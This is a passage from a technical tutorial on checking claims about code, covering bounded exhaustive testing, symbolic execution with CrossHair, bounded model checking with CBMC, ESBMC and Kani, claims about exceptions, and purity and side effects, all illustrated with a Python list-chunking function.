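If this program finishes without an error, the bounded claim is true. *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (2020) calls this method bounded exhaustive testing and notes that exhaustive testing can serve as a proof.

The number of calls grows quickly, however. There are over 11 billion lists of at most ten items between 0 and 9. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Compiled code that makes 100 million calls a second can try them all in 43 seconds, and Python, at a million calls a second, takes 72 minutes. With two 32-bit arguments, even the compiled code would take about 5,800 years.

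Many of these calls are redundant. `chunk` copies the items without checking their values, so one list of distinct items can stand for all lists of the same length. That reduces the 124 calls to 20, one for each combination of length and size. Tools can find such groups of equivalent inputs automatically.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of some of its input values. Suppose `items` is `[a, b]` and `size` is an unknown number s of at least 1. On the first pass, the program appends `items[0:s]` and sets `i` to s. The loop condition then asks whether 2 is greater than s, and since both answers are possible, the tool follows each of them:

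- If s is 2 or more, the loop ends. The only piece is `[a, b]`, so joining the pieces gives back `items`.
- If s is less than 2, it must be 1. The first piece is `[a]`, the second pass appends `[b]` and sets `i` to 2, and the loop ends. Joining the pieces again gives `[a, b]`.

These two paths cover every `size` from 1 upward and all values of `a` and `b`. To rule out impossible paths, the tool collects the conditions along each path and passes them to an SMT solver. This program searches for values that satisfy a logical formula over numbers, arrays and other data types, or shows that none exist. A third pass would require both s ≥ 1 and 2 > 2s, which no number satisfies.

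*Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) explains how CrossHair does this for Python. CrossHair calls the real function but passes in stand-in objects. A stand-in for an integer holds a formula instead of a number, and every operation on it extends the formula. At each branch, CrossHair uses the solver Z3 to check which directions are possible, picks one, and records the choice so that a later run can take the other.

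The weakness of this method is the number of paths. An `if` inside a loop can double the number on every pass, so twenty passes can produce over a million paths.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking puts all the paths into one formula. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, date the method to 1999. It has five steps:

1. Choose a number k and replace the loop with k copies of its body, each inside an `if` with the loop's condition.
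2. Give every assigned value its own name, which turns each assignment into an equation.
3. Add the negation of the claim.
4. Pass the formula to a solver.
5. Read the answer. Values that satisfy the formula are a counterexample. If there are none, the claim holds for every run of at most k passes.

For a two-item list and k = 2, the first two steps turn `chunk` into this:

```python
i0 = 0
if 2 > i0:
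    piece1 = items[i0:i0+size]
    i1 = i0 + size
    if 2 > i1:
        piece2 = items[i1:i1+size]
        i2 = i1 + size
        assert not 2 > i2
```

The last line checks whether two copies were enough. Let $s$ be the size, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of items in the two pieces, with $n_2 = 0$ if there is no second piece. The code then becomes

$$s \ge 1,\quad i_1 = s,\quad i_2 = i_1 + s,\quad n_1 = \min(s, 2),\quad n_2 = \begin{cases}\min(s,\, 2 - i_1) & \text{if } 2 > i_1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

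Suppose the claim is that every piece has exactly `size` items. Its negation is

$$n_1 \ne s \quad\text{or}\quad (2 > i_1 \ \text{and}\ n_2 \ne s).$$

The solver can return $s = 3$, because $n_1$ is then 2. The call `chunk([a, b], 3)` is a counterexample, since it returns a single piece with two items.

Now suppose the claim is that the pieces contain two items in total. The negation is $n_1 + n_2 \ne 2$. If $s$ is 1, the sum is 1 + 1, and if $s$ is 2 or more, it is 2 + 0. No values satisfy the formula, so the solver's answer is "none", and the claim holds for all two-item lists and all positive sizes. A solver can also stop without an answer or run out of time.

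Tools write the formula differently. CBMC, a widely used checker for C, normally turns every number into bits, so adding two 32-bit numbers becomes a chain of 32 small adders. A SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, then sets one variable at a time and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of values that caused it, so it never tries that combination again. ESBMC, which began as an offshoot of CBMC, leaves the arithmetic to an SMT solver instead. Dantas and colleagues, who include ESBMC's lead developer, write that this gives smaller formulas that are easier to solve.

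### Checking that the loop had enough copies

The `assert` at the end of the unrolled code is an unwinding assertion, which fails if the loop would need another pass after the last copy. It always holds with two copies and a positive size, because `i2` is at least 2. The result therefore covers every run on a two-item list.

With only one copy, the assertion fails for a size of 1. Without the assertion, the tool would ignore runs that need a second pass and confirm the false claim that `chunk` always returns a single piece for a two-item list. If the claim also allowed a size of 0, the assertion would fail for every k, because the loop would never end.

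*Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to another checker for C, gives the verdict for each of these cases. The tool returns FALSE if it finds a counterexample, TRUE if it finds none and has fully unrolled every loop, and UNKNOWN otherwise. It can also start with k = 0 and raise k by one until it reaches a definite verdict. *CBMC* (2023) gives the example of a binary search for which six copies are enough. According to the same source, users have to turn on unwinding assertions with an option, and CBMC can only find bugs in programs with unbounded loops, not prove their absence.

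When all unwinding assertions hold, the result no longer depends on k. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) calls the guarantee unconditional in that case and gives the example of cryptographic code whose loops always run 256 times. Other loops run too many times for this to be practical. *Proving Safety with Trace Automata and Bounded Model Checking* (2014) describes a loop that makes a million passes, so the assertion fails for every smaller k. If the number of passes is itself an arbitrary 32-bit input, k has to be about 4.3 billion.

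### What makes the formula hard

When a tool has already unrolled a program's loops and all the program's data have a fixed width, such as 32 bits, a single input is enough to refute a false claim about all inputs, and running the unrolled program on that input is quick. Claims with such short, easily checked refutations belong to the class coNP.

These bounded claims are also coNP-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem in coNP. For any logical formula with true-or-false variables, a short program can take the variables as arguments and compute the formula. The claim that the program never returns true holds exactly when the formula has no solution. Every known method for settling all such claims takes exponential time in the worst case.

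Solvers often do far better than the worst case. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) explains that the formula asks only whether certain values exist, a type of question that they handle well. A few features of code cause most of the trouble:

- **Nested loops.** With 20 copies of each loop, two nested loops give 400 copies of the inner body and three give 8,000.
- **Multiplication and division.** To refute the claim that no two whole numbers above 1 multiply to a given n, the solver has to factor n, which is hard for large numbers.
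- **Memory.** If a program writes through a pointer that could lead to any of ten objects, the formula has to allow for all ten.
- **Strings and dates.** CrossHair often can't express regular expressions, date parsing or hashing as formulas. It then continues with one concrete value, and that run no longer covers the others.
- **Library calls.** If the source code of a called function is missing, or the function talks to a database, somebody has to supply a model of what it does.

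Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, show how much arithmetic can slow a check. They ran Kani, a Rust checker that uses CBMC internally, on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. The algorithm is a loop of three short lines that takes at most 93 passes for 64-bit numbers. With 94 copies of the loop, Kani hadn't finished after an hour, although the bound was large enough and the question was finite.

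Calls between functions can also multiply the work. In Hifitime, a Rust library for handling time, 57 of 158 checks exceeded a limit of 60 seconds because Kani unrolled the same loop inside every function that used it. The usual remedy is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true through every pass and can replace the unrolled copies. For one loop in the library, an invariant reduced the time from 91.8 seconds to 0.2.

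### Checkers for C and Rust

Users of Kani write a harness, which looks like a unit test but takes arbitrary values instead of fixed ones. Delmas and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, report eleven bugs that other testing had missed. One was in a function that decides how much data fits into a network packet, and it appeared only near the point where a number starts to need two bytes instead of one. Fuzzing, which runs code on automatically generated inputs, called the function 16.8 million times in more than ten minutes without a failure, while Kani found a counterexample in 20 seconds.

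They also list eight open-source projects that run Kani on every code change. A full run takes from under a minute to 69 minutes. One project takes 21 minutes to run 34 harnesses, and another takes 23 minutes to run 102. These projects chose to adopt Kani, so their code probably suits it better than average code does.

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), describes the largest test of the method. Their tool generated harnesses for 16,748 of the library's 33,955 functions. It skipped the rest, mostly because they work for many types and the tool can't choose one. Kani verified 11,970 functions, about 35% of the total. The other 4,778 harnesses failed because of missing models, timeouts or unsupported features.

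Most of these proofs show only that a function never does certain things whose effect the language leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array, not that it returns the right result. The campaign found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, which Cook and colleagues attribute to the library's earlier testing. Some failed harnesses also used inputs no sensible caller would supply, such as a duration with more than a billion nanoseconds in its nanosecond field.

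KLEE applies symbolic execution to compiled C programs. KLEE researchers usually measure how much of the code a search reaches in a fixed time. *Empc* (2025) ran it for ten hours on each of eight programs, with 32 gigabytes of memory per run. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing the next path, also with a ten-hour limit, on programs such as the calculator `bc`. For programs of this size, KLEE is mainly useful for finding counterexamples.

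### Checkers for Python

ESBMC gained support for Python in 2024. Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues tested it on 85 small programs in *ESBMC-Python* (2024), and it gave the right verdict on each in about 30 milliseconds. In one example, it checked the claim that the factorial of a number from 1 to 5 is never 120, and returned the counterexample 5. The only built-in types it supported at that time were integers, decimal numbers and true-or-false values, so it couldn't have checked `chunk`, which needs lists.

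CrossHair does support lists. The user writes the claim into the function's description:

```python
def chunk(items: list[int], size: int) -> list[list[int]]:
    '''
    pre: size >= 1
    post: sum(__return__, []) == items
    '''
```

The `pre` line restricts the inputs, and the `post` line gives the condition the result must meet. Longer lists keep adding paths, so CrossHair can't finish this search and stops at its time limit. If it has found no counterexample by then, the claim for all lists is undecided.

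Granberry and colleagues tried CrossHair on 5,406 functions from eleven popular web applications. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the claims, and CrossHair got 30 seconds for each condition. Without further help it could run only 4.5% of the functions, mainly because the others needed a web framework or a database. The model then wrote stand-ins for these, which raised the share to 81%. With the stand-ins, the outcomes were:

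| Outcome | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| CrossHair explored every path and found no violation | 3.6% |
| It checked at least 25 paths and found no violation | 28.6% |
| It checked 1 to 24 paths and found no violation | 10.0% |
| It reported a counterexample or a crash | 39.1% |
| It could not check any path | 18.7% |

Even the 3.6% depend on the stand-ins being accurate, and the counterexamples require more caution. Another model call reviewed the 2,113 functions with a reported violation and classified only 241 (11%) as having real bugs. Most of the other violations were reported because the stand-ins could return rows that the real database would never contain. Some were reported because the claims were too strong, and for someone checking an explanation, these violations would correctly refute false claims.

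Running each counterexample on the real program is a good way to separate real bugs from false alarms. Granberry and colleagues did this for every suspected bug and kept only those that the run reproduced. The whole procedure cost at least $2,821 in model calls, or about 52 cents per function.

The same model found 1,824 bugs just by reading the code, while the full procedure found 1,050, including 221 found by CrossHair. But the model missed 45 of those 221 both when it read the code and when it wrote the claims. Most of the 45 involved inputs that look harmless, such as an empty list.

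*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses CrossHair to check claims that a person has approved. A model writes a Python program together with assertions, and the system translates both into structured English, mostly by fixed rules. For a sorting function, the user might read that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input. After the user approves or corrects the text, CrossHair searches for inputs that violate the assertions, and any it finds go back to the model for a repair.

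The share of programs that passed all tests was between 28.7% and 73.2% at first, depending on the model and the benchmark, and rose to between 65.4% and 93.5%. In these runs, another language model with access to the correct solution played the user. Eight people also tried the system on eight tasks. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure the system without CrossHair, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the bounded check.

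### The small-scope hypothesis

The small-scope hypothesis is that most bugs show up on some small input. If it is true, checking every input up to a low bound will find most false claims.

There is some evidence that small inputs are often enough to expose bugs. In experiments with programs in the language Whiley, *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) found that larger bounds brought diminishing benefits. *Etna* (2026), a comparison of random-testing tools, reports that small binary search trees were generally enough to expose bugs and that larger trees sometimes made the tools perform worse.

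*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) tests a related idea, that a bug in a program that computes large arrays of numbers tends to affect many positions of the output. Its tool found 226 bugs by comparing one position at a time, 218 of them at the first position it tried.

All of this evidence is limited to bugs that researchers know about. A bug that affects one position in a million would probably have escaped the search and so be missing from the 226. Likewise, if people mostly test small inputs, they will mostly find bugs that small inputs trigger.

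Some bugs break the rule. Granberry and colleagues found that changing a password in the chat application Zulip causes a server error if the new password is longer than 100 characters. Checking every password up to that length would miss this error. Similarly, the claim that `chunk` never returns more than four pieces holds for all 124 calls from the start of this section, but `chunk([0, 0, 0, 0, 0], 1)` returns five. It is therefore sensible to choose a bound larger than any constant in the code or the claim.

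An input can also be short but contain a huge number. Farias and colleagues found a division by zero in the specification of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. A square-root function added 1 to a number of fixed width, and the result wrapped around to zero. This happens only for the largest number that fits, so testing the numbers from 0 to 1,000 would never reveal it. ESBMC found it because bounded model checking limits the number of passes through a loop but lets numbers take any value that fits their type.

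### Reporting the bound

A verdict from a bounded check has to include the bound. For the 124 calls, the verdict is "confirmed for lists of at most four items, each 0 or 1, and sizes from 1 to 4". The claim for all lists remains undecided. If the check used a solver, the record should also include the number of loop copies, whether the unwinding assertions held, and any stand-ins for libraries or databases.

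The assumptions about the inputs belong there too. Delmas and colleagues warn that an impossible assumption makes every claim pass, because no inputs are left to violate the claim. Someone who accidentally requires `size` to be both positive and less than 1 will get "confirmed" for any claim. An easy safeguard is to add an obviously false claim, such as `1 == 2`, and accept the other verdicts only if the tool refutes it.

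## Exceptions

The bounded checks of `chunk` used sizes from 1 upward, so they did not cover the case where `size` is 0. Explanations often describe such cases with a sentence like "it raises a `ValueError` if `size` is 0". A function that raises an exception stops without returning a value, and the exception passes up through the calling functions until one catches it or the program ends.

There are four common kinds of claim about an exception E: that a function raises E on a stated input, that it can raise E, that it raises E exactly when some condition C holds, and that it never raises anything. "Exactly when" combines two claims about all inputs, so the table has five rows:

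| Claim | Level | What confirms it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `f` raises E on input `x` | $\Sigma_1$ | a run on `x` that raises E | a run on `x` that ends in another way |
| `f` can raise E | $\Sigma_1$ | one input that makes `f` raise E | a proof |
| whenever C holds, `f` raises E | $\Pi_2$ | a proof | an input that meets C, with a run that ends without E |
| `f` raises E only if C holds | $\Pi_1$ | a proof | an input that doesn't meet C but makes `f` raise E |
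| `f` never raises anything | $\Pi_1$ | a proof | any input that makes `f` raise an exception |

The levels apply when there are infinitely many inputs and a machine can check the condition. The "whenever" claim has the highest level because it also requires every run on such an input to end.

### Two claims about `chunk`

The claim "It raises a `TypeError` when `items` is `None`" is true. The call `chunk(None, 2)` sets `out` and `i`, then fails at `len(items)` because `None` has no length. One run confirms this for a `size` of 2, and reading the code shows that it holds for every other size, because the function fails before it reads `size`. The claim that it raises a `TypeError` only when `items` is `None` would be false. `chunk([1], "2")` also raises one, because Python can't add a number and a string.

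The claim "It raises a `ValueError` when `size` is 0" is false, and one run refutes it, since `chunk([], 0)` returns `[]`. With a non-empty list, the endless loop causes a timeout or exhausts memory, but doesn't raise a `ValueError`. If the explanation makes the claim only for non-empty lists, refuting it takes a proof that the loop never ends. The mistake is easy to make because Python programmers often write this function with `range(0, len(items), size)`, which does raise a `ValueError` when `size` is 0.

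Kang and colleagues found a similar error in a model-written comment. According to the comment, the code throws a `MathException` if the shape parameter of a gamma distribution isn't positive, but it actually returns `NaN` ("not a number"). One call with a shape of −1 shows that the comment is wrong.

### Tests that expect an exception

A test for an exception makes the call and looks at how it ends:

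```python
def check(error, items, size):
    try:
        chunk(items, size)
    except MemoryError:
        return "undecided"
    except error:
        return "confirmed"
    except Exception:
        return "refuted"
    return "refuted"
```

`check(TypeError, None, 2)` returns "confirmed" and `check(ValueError, [], 0)` returns "refuted". The order of the `except` lines matters because a `MemoryError` is a kind of `Exception` in Python. Without the first of these lines, the test would confirm the vague claim "it raises an exception when `size` is 0" once `chunk([1], 0)` had filled the memory. The test still needs an external time limit.

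A test can also get the right exception for the wrong reason. `chunk(None)` raises a `TypeError` too, but only because the second argument is missing. The traceback, Python's list of the calls in progress when the error occurred, shows whether `chunk` had started. *Documentation vs. Code Patterns* (Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim, 2026) lists three ways to test for an exception in Java, one of which has a similar problem. It marks the whole test method as expecting an exception, so the test also passes if the setup code raises that exception. `assertThrows` avoids this when the programmer puts only the relevant call inside it.

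It also matters whether the exception leaves the function. *Exceptional Behaviors* (Hora and Fraser, 2026) recorded every exception while running the test suites of 25 Python systems. A function in the web framework Flask raised a `ValueError` in 441 of 448 calls, but caught it each time and returned `False`. Someone reading the code may say that the function "raises a `ValueError`", although the exception never reaches a caller. In an explanation meant for callers, "raises" should refer only to exceptions that leave the function.

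Exceptions can be very rare in ordinary runs. About 21% of the methods in the study raised an exception at least once, and the median method in this group raised one in 10% of its calls. But one method in Python's email library raised an exception in only one of 9,188 calls, when its argument was an empty string. Without that call, thousands of successful runs in the test suite would have supported the false claim that the method never raises an exception.

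### Turning documentation into tests

Javadoc, Java's documentation format, has a `@throws` tag for naming an exception and the condition that triggers it. *@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) turned some of these descriptions into tests. The tool looked for statements about null, Java's counterpart of `None`, such as that a method throws an `IllegalArgumentException` "if the map is null". It then called the methods with random inputs and flagged any behaviour that disagreed with the documentation. It found 29 inconsistencies in seven projects. Tan and colleagues reported 16 of them to the developers, who had confirmed and fixed five by publication.

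Jdoctor, a later tool, translates comments about more than null values. In *Translating code comments to procedure specifications*, Blasi, Goffi and colleagues (2018) report 92% precision and 83% recall for its translations. They also gave the specifications to Randoop, a random test generator, which then produced fewer false alarms and revealed more defects. Without specifications, such a tool can't tell whether an exception is a bug or the documented response to a bad argument.

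Language models can process much more loosely worded descriptions, but their predictions may not depend on them. Hossain and colleagues studied three systems that predict whether a test should expect an exception. Removing the `@throws` descriptions lowered accuracy by at most 0.54 percentage points, even on examples that had contained one. For one system, replacing three or four influential tokens, often line breaks, was usually enough to reverse a correct prediction. That system had scored 100% on developer-written tests, but the score counts only tests that should expect an exception, so a system that always predicts an exception would also get 100%. If a model would have written the same test without the description, the test is poor evidence of whether the description is correct.

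### Searching for an input

To confirm that a function can raise E, a tool can start from the `raise` statement and work backward. Take these two functions:

```python
def checked_chunk(items, size):
    if size < 1:
        raise ValueError
    return chunk(items, size)

def rows(words, width):
    return checked_chunk(words, width - 1)
```

The program reaches the `raise` statement if `size < 1`. Since `rows` passes `width - 1` as `size`, the condition becomes `width - 1 < 1`, or `width < 2`, so the call `rows([], 1)` raises a `ValueError`. A symbolic execution tool would send such a condition to a solver.

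*exLong* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the condition to a language model instead. The tool runs a project's ordinary tests to find a chain of calls that leads to the method with the chosen `throw` statement, Java's version of `raise`. It collects the conditions along the chain, rewrites them in terms of the first method's arguments, and asks the model for a test. In one case, triggering the exception required the name of a class that exists but isn't a kind of file factory. GPT-3.5 wrote a test that compiled but didn't trigger the exception, while exLong's test triggered it by using the name of Java's string class.

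On 434 examples, exLong produced a working test for the chosen statement 59% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5. The name of the developers' own test often reveals the condition. When that name was removed from the prompt, GPT-3.5's rate fell to 32%, while exLong's stayed about the same, at 60%. Giving exLong's information to GPT-4o, a stronger model, raised its rate from 56% to 65%. All these models are now old, but the gain from supplying the condition is still informative.

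The rates were much lower when the tools had to cover whole projects. Of 649 `throw` statements, exLong reached 29%, EvoSuite (a search-based test generator) 21%, and Randoop 19%. If no tool reaches a statement, the claim "it can raise E" remains undecided, because the statement may be unreachable or the tools may have missed the right input.

### Why a few tests can't establish "exactly when"

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, removed the exception code from 304 Java methods and had models write it again from the developers' tests. For 263 methods, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B wrote code that passed all the tests. They compared these methods with the originals manually, with Claude Opus 5 as an additional judge, and found that 65 still behaved differently. Of those 65, 41 raised the exception on too few inputs and 8 on too many.

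One of these methods adds a video file to a blog post. The original raises an exception if the post already has an embed code, even an empty one. The model's version allows an empty embed code. The developers' test used "something" as the embed code, for which both versions raise the exception, so it didn't detect the difference.

An explanation can contain the same error. For example, "it raises an exception exactly when the embed code is non-empty" passes the developers' test but is wrong. Better tests use inputs close to the boundary of the condition, such as null, an empty string and a string with one character. More tests generally help too. With GPT-5 Mini, 95% of the answers passed the developers' tests, but only 77% also passed a larger set of automatically generated tests, which had an average of 77 tests per method.

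### Checks that read the code

Java's compiler checks some claims about exceptions without running the code. A method must either catch a checked exception or declare it in its signature. When Zhong and colleagues removed `catch` blocks, four of their 304 methods stopped compiling for this reason. If a method compiles and declares no checked exceptions, none can leave it except through a few loopholes in the language. But a method can declare an exception that it never throws. The rule also exempts unchecked exceptions, which include those for null values, illegal arguments and out-of-bounds array positions.

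Exception-flow analysis applies the same idea to all exceptions and infers the declarations itself:

1. For each function, collect the exceptions that its own statements can raise.
2. Add the exceptions that can leave the functions it calls.
3. Remove those that it catches, and add any that its handlers raise.
4. Repeat until no function's set changes.

The last step is necessary because functions can call each other in a circle. It always ends, since the sets only grow and a program has finitely many exception types. Here is an example:

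```python
def load(path):
    try:
        return parse(read(path))
    except ValueError:
        return None
```

Suppose `read` can raise `FileNotFoundError` and `UnicodeDecodeError`, and `parse` can raise `KeyError`. `load` catches the `UnicodeDecodeError` because it is a kind of `ValueError`, so the set for `load` is `FileNotFoundError` and `KeyError`. If the sets for `read` and `parse` are complete, this confirms that no `ValueError` leaves `load`. It doesn't settle whether `load` can raise a `KeyError`, because the analysis ignores conditions and `read` may never return a text that causes one.

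Null analysis looks for one common cause of exceptions. It tracks whether each variable is null, not null or possibly null at each point in the code, and reports any use that would fail on null. After `if items is None: return []`, for example, `items` can't be `None` in the rest of the function. Mypy does this for Python as part of type checking, and it rejects the call `chunk(None, 2)`. As with other type errors, a warning doesn't prove that the exception can occur.

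These checks differ in what they miss:

| Check | Exceptions from libraries | Exhausted memory | Interrupts | Errors caught and raised again as another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a test | noticed if the run triggers them | noticed if the run exhausts it | noticed only if one arrives during the test | the test sees only the final type |
| exLong | left out by default | missed | missed | the test has to expect the final type |
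| Java's declarations | checked exceptions only | missed | covered where a waiting call declares them | the final type, if it is checked |
| exception-flow analysis | requires the library's code or a description of it | usually left out | usually left out | covered if the analysis can identify the new type |
| null analysis | only errors caused by null | missed | missed | doesn't track them |

An exception analysis is more useful if it excludes `MemoryError` and `KeyboardInterrupt` by convention and records the exclusion with its verdict. Almost any Python operation can run out of memory, and a user can press Ctrl+C at almost any moment, so an analysis that included these exceptions would list them for nearly every function.

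### Asking a model whether a run will fail

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict if a program will succeed or stop with an error, the simplest question about exceptions. In its task, PrEx, a model is given a program in a small C-like language and the language's formal rules. The model must predict the outcome and, if there is an error, identify the rule that describes it. The 2,946 programs consist of 491 valid ones and five faulty versions of each.

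In a second set of tests, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction, for example. These results are for the three best models under one of the two rule formats. People wrote the short programs (median 19 lines), and a random generator produced the long ones (median 786 lines).

| Model | Short | Long | Short, symbols swapped | Long, symbols swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
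| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98% | 90% | 71% | 57% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99% | 76% | 78% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 97% | 77% | 78% | 44% |

The most common mistake on the short programs was calling a faulty program valid, which would confirm a false claim that the program runs without errors. The swapped symbols are artificial, but real libraries also change what operators do. Dividing by zero raises an exception for ordinary Python numbers, while the numerical library NumPy normally gives a warning and returns infinity or `NaN`.

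The test covers only open models of moderate size, so stronger models may do better. The test is also easier than it looks, because an ordinary C compiler would reject three of the five errors (a misplaced `break`, a misplaced `continue` and an undeclared variable) without running the program. Running the program gives the answer for the other two, division by zero and remainder by zero.

### When a claim needs a proof

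One run is enough to check a claim about a stated input, as long as the run ends. One run can also confirm that a function can raise a particular exception, once somebody has found an input that triggers it. Claims that a function never raises the exception, raises it only if some condition holds, or raises it whenever that condition holds need a proof if they cover infinitely many inputs, though some of these proofs are short.

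One example is the claim that `chunk` never raises an exception for a list of integers and an integer `size`. If we ignore memory and interrupts, we only need to check the operations in the code. Python can always take the length of a list, compare or add two integers, and append to a list. A slice that runs past the end of a list returns a shorter list instead of raising an exception. The type derivation for `chunk` shows that the values keep these types on every pass, so no operation can fail, even when `size` is 0 and the loop never ends.

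If the code used `items[i+size-1]` instead of the slice, this argument would fail, because reading a single position past the end raises an `IndexError`. Running `chunk([1], 2)` once would refute the claim. Proving a narrower claim, such as that no error occurs when the list's length is a multiple of a positive `size`, would require a loop invariant about the value of `i`.

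## Purity and side effects

A function can return the right value and still empty the caller's list, write a file or send an email. Anything a function does besides returning a value is a side effect. Explanations often rule out all side effects with the sentence "this function is pure".

Programmers don't agree on what that sentence means. According to *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems* (2025), there seems to be no universally accepted definition, though a common idea is that pure code finishes, gives deterministic results and has no effects. Sălcianu and Rinard, in *Purity and Side Effect Analysis for Java Programs*, call a method pure if it changes nothing that existed before the call, so a method that returns the current time can be pure. Pearce (2010), in *Modular Purity Analysis for Java*, also rules out input and output. It is therefore easier to check five separate claims:

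- The function leaves its arguments unchanged.
- It leaves shared state unchanged, meaning variables and objects that other code can reach without the arguments.
- It does no input or output.
- It returns the same result for the same arguments.
- It is safe to call twice, meaning that an immediate second call changes nothing further.

Four short functions show that these claims are independent of their neighbors in the list:

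```python
calls = 0
rate = 2

def count(x):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    return x

def show(x):
    print(x)

def convert(x):
    return x * rate

def add_zero(xs):
    xs.append(0)
```

| Function | Arguments unchanged | Shared state unchanged | No input or output | Same result | Safe to call twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| `show` | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
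| `convert` | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| `add_zero` | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

`convert` fails the claim about results because other code can change `rate` between two calls. For any two neighboring columns, neither claim implies the other, because one function satisfies only the first claim and another satisfies only the second.

### A variant that empties the list

`chunk` leaves `items` unchanged. It reads the length, copies slices, and appends only to `out`, a list it has created itself. This variant does not:

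```python
def take(items, size):
    piece = []
    while items and len(piece) < size:
        piece.append(items.pop(0))
    return piece

def take_chunks(items, size):
    out = []
    while items:
        out.append(take(items, size))
    return out
```

`take_chunks([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)` returns `[[1, 2], [3, 4], [5]]`, just like `chunk`, so a check of the output passes. But `items.pop(0)` removes the first item from the caller's own list, which is empty at the end. A check for this needs a copy from before the call:

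```python
before = copy.deepcopy(items)
pieces = take_chunks(items, 2)
assert sum(pieces, []) == before
assert items == before
```

The first assertion holds and the second fails. Without the saved copy, a test that compares the joined pieces with `items` would also fail, but it would seem to show that the pieces are wrong. The copy must be deep, because an ordinary copy of a list shares its elements with the original, so a change inside an element would appear in both.

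Mutable elements cause another problem, even with `chunk`. Suppose `rows` is `[[1], [2], [3]]` and `pieces` is `chunk(rows, 2)`. The pieces contain the same inner lists as `rows`, so `pieces[0][0].append(9)` turns `rows` into `[[1, 9], [2], [3]]`. `chunk` has changed nothing, but its caller can now change the input through the output. Sălcianu and Rinard call a parameter read-only if the method changes nothing reachable from it, and safe if the method also creates no new path by which outside code can reach those objects. In `chunk`, the parameter `items` is read-only but not safe.

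A method that changes nothing can still create a security hole by sharing internal data with its caller. *ReIm & ReImInfer* (Huang, Milanova and colleagues, 2012) describes such a method in an early version of Java, which returned the list of people who had signed a piece of code. The method returned the internal array itself, so a malicious caller could add a trusted signer.

### Watching a run

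A copy of the arguments doesn't reveal changes elsewhere in memory, so a broader check takes a snapshot of all the state that matters before and after the call. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) does this for simulated tools that language models can call. It labels a function a "write" if any successful call changed the state, and a "read" otherwise. This gave 49 writes and 79 reads. Sixteen of the writes are unsafe to call twice. (To test this, one compares the state after the first call with the state after the second.)

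A function is labelled "write" if an observed call changed something and "read" if none did, so a "read" label doesn't prove that the function never changes anything. Snapshots also miss changes to any state they don't record. One of the 49 functions, `cd`, changes only the current directory, which the original benchmark's checker never compares. Snapshots also can't show which writes are destructive. The two human judges disagreed with the two language models on three functions, for example about whether overwriting a file's content counts as deleting it.

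Snapshots of memory don't cover files and networks. A program has to make a system call to use either, and a tracing tool such as `strace` on Linux can record these calls. Python makes many of its own while it starts, so the trace has to be compared with one from a run that does everything except call the function. The trace can still mislead, because `print` often stores its text in a buffer and the system call may come only after the function has returned. Reading the clock usually needs no system call on Linux, so it won't appear in the trace.

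Another check is to deny the function access, for example by running it in a container with a read-only file system and no network. If `chunk` still returns its usual result, it didn't need to write files or use the network. But a function can catch the error from a failed connection and carry on, so the sandbox should also record refused attempts.

One clean run shows that the function caused no effect the tools could detect with those arguments in that environment. The function may still write a warning to a file whenever the list has more than 10,000 items. As with other safety claims, more clean runs can't rule this out for every input. Denying access in every run prevents the effect even if the code attempts it.

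### Why determinism takes two runs

A single run can't refute the claim that a function always returns the same result for the same input. If `convert(10)` returns 20 in one run and 30 in another, each result is consistent with the claim on its own, but together they refute it.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, make this distinction precise. A trace property sorts individual runs into allowed and forbidden ones, and a program has the property if all its runs are allowed. One of their examples is that a system never writes to the network after reading a file. A hyperproperty instead sorts whole sets of runs. For a function whose set of finished runs is $T$, determinism is the hyperproperty

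$$\text{for all } t, t' \in T:\quad \text{in}(t) = \text{in}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{out}(t) = \text{out}(t').$$

No trace property can express determinism, because a trace property applies to each run separately. A program that always returns 20 for the input 10 is deterministic, so the property would have to allow the run that returns 20. It would also have to allow the run that returns 30, since a program that always returns 30 is deterministic too. It would then accept a program that sometimes returns 20 and sometimes returns 30, which is not deterministic.

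Standard runtime monitors, which watch one run at a time, therefore can't check determinism, as Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) note in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*. To check it, a monitor has to store earlier runs and compare each new one with them. As with flaky tests, the hidden inputs, here the value of `rate`, also have to differ between runs.

For a proof, one can turn the two runs into one. The method, called self-composition, places a second copy of the program after the first and renames its variables. Both copies get the same arguments, but each has its own hidden inputs. For `convert` this gives:

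```python
def compare(x, rate1, rate2):
    assert x * rate1 == x * rate2
```

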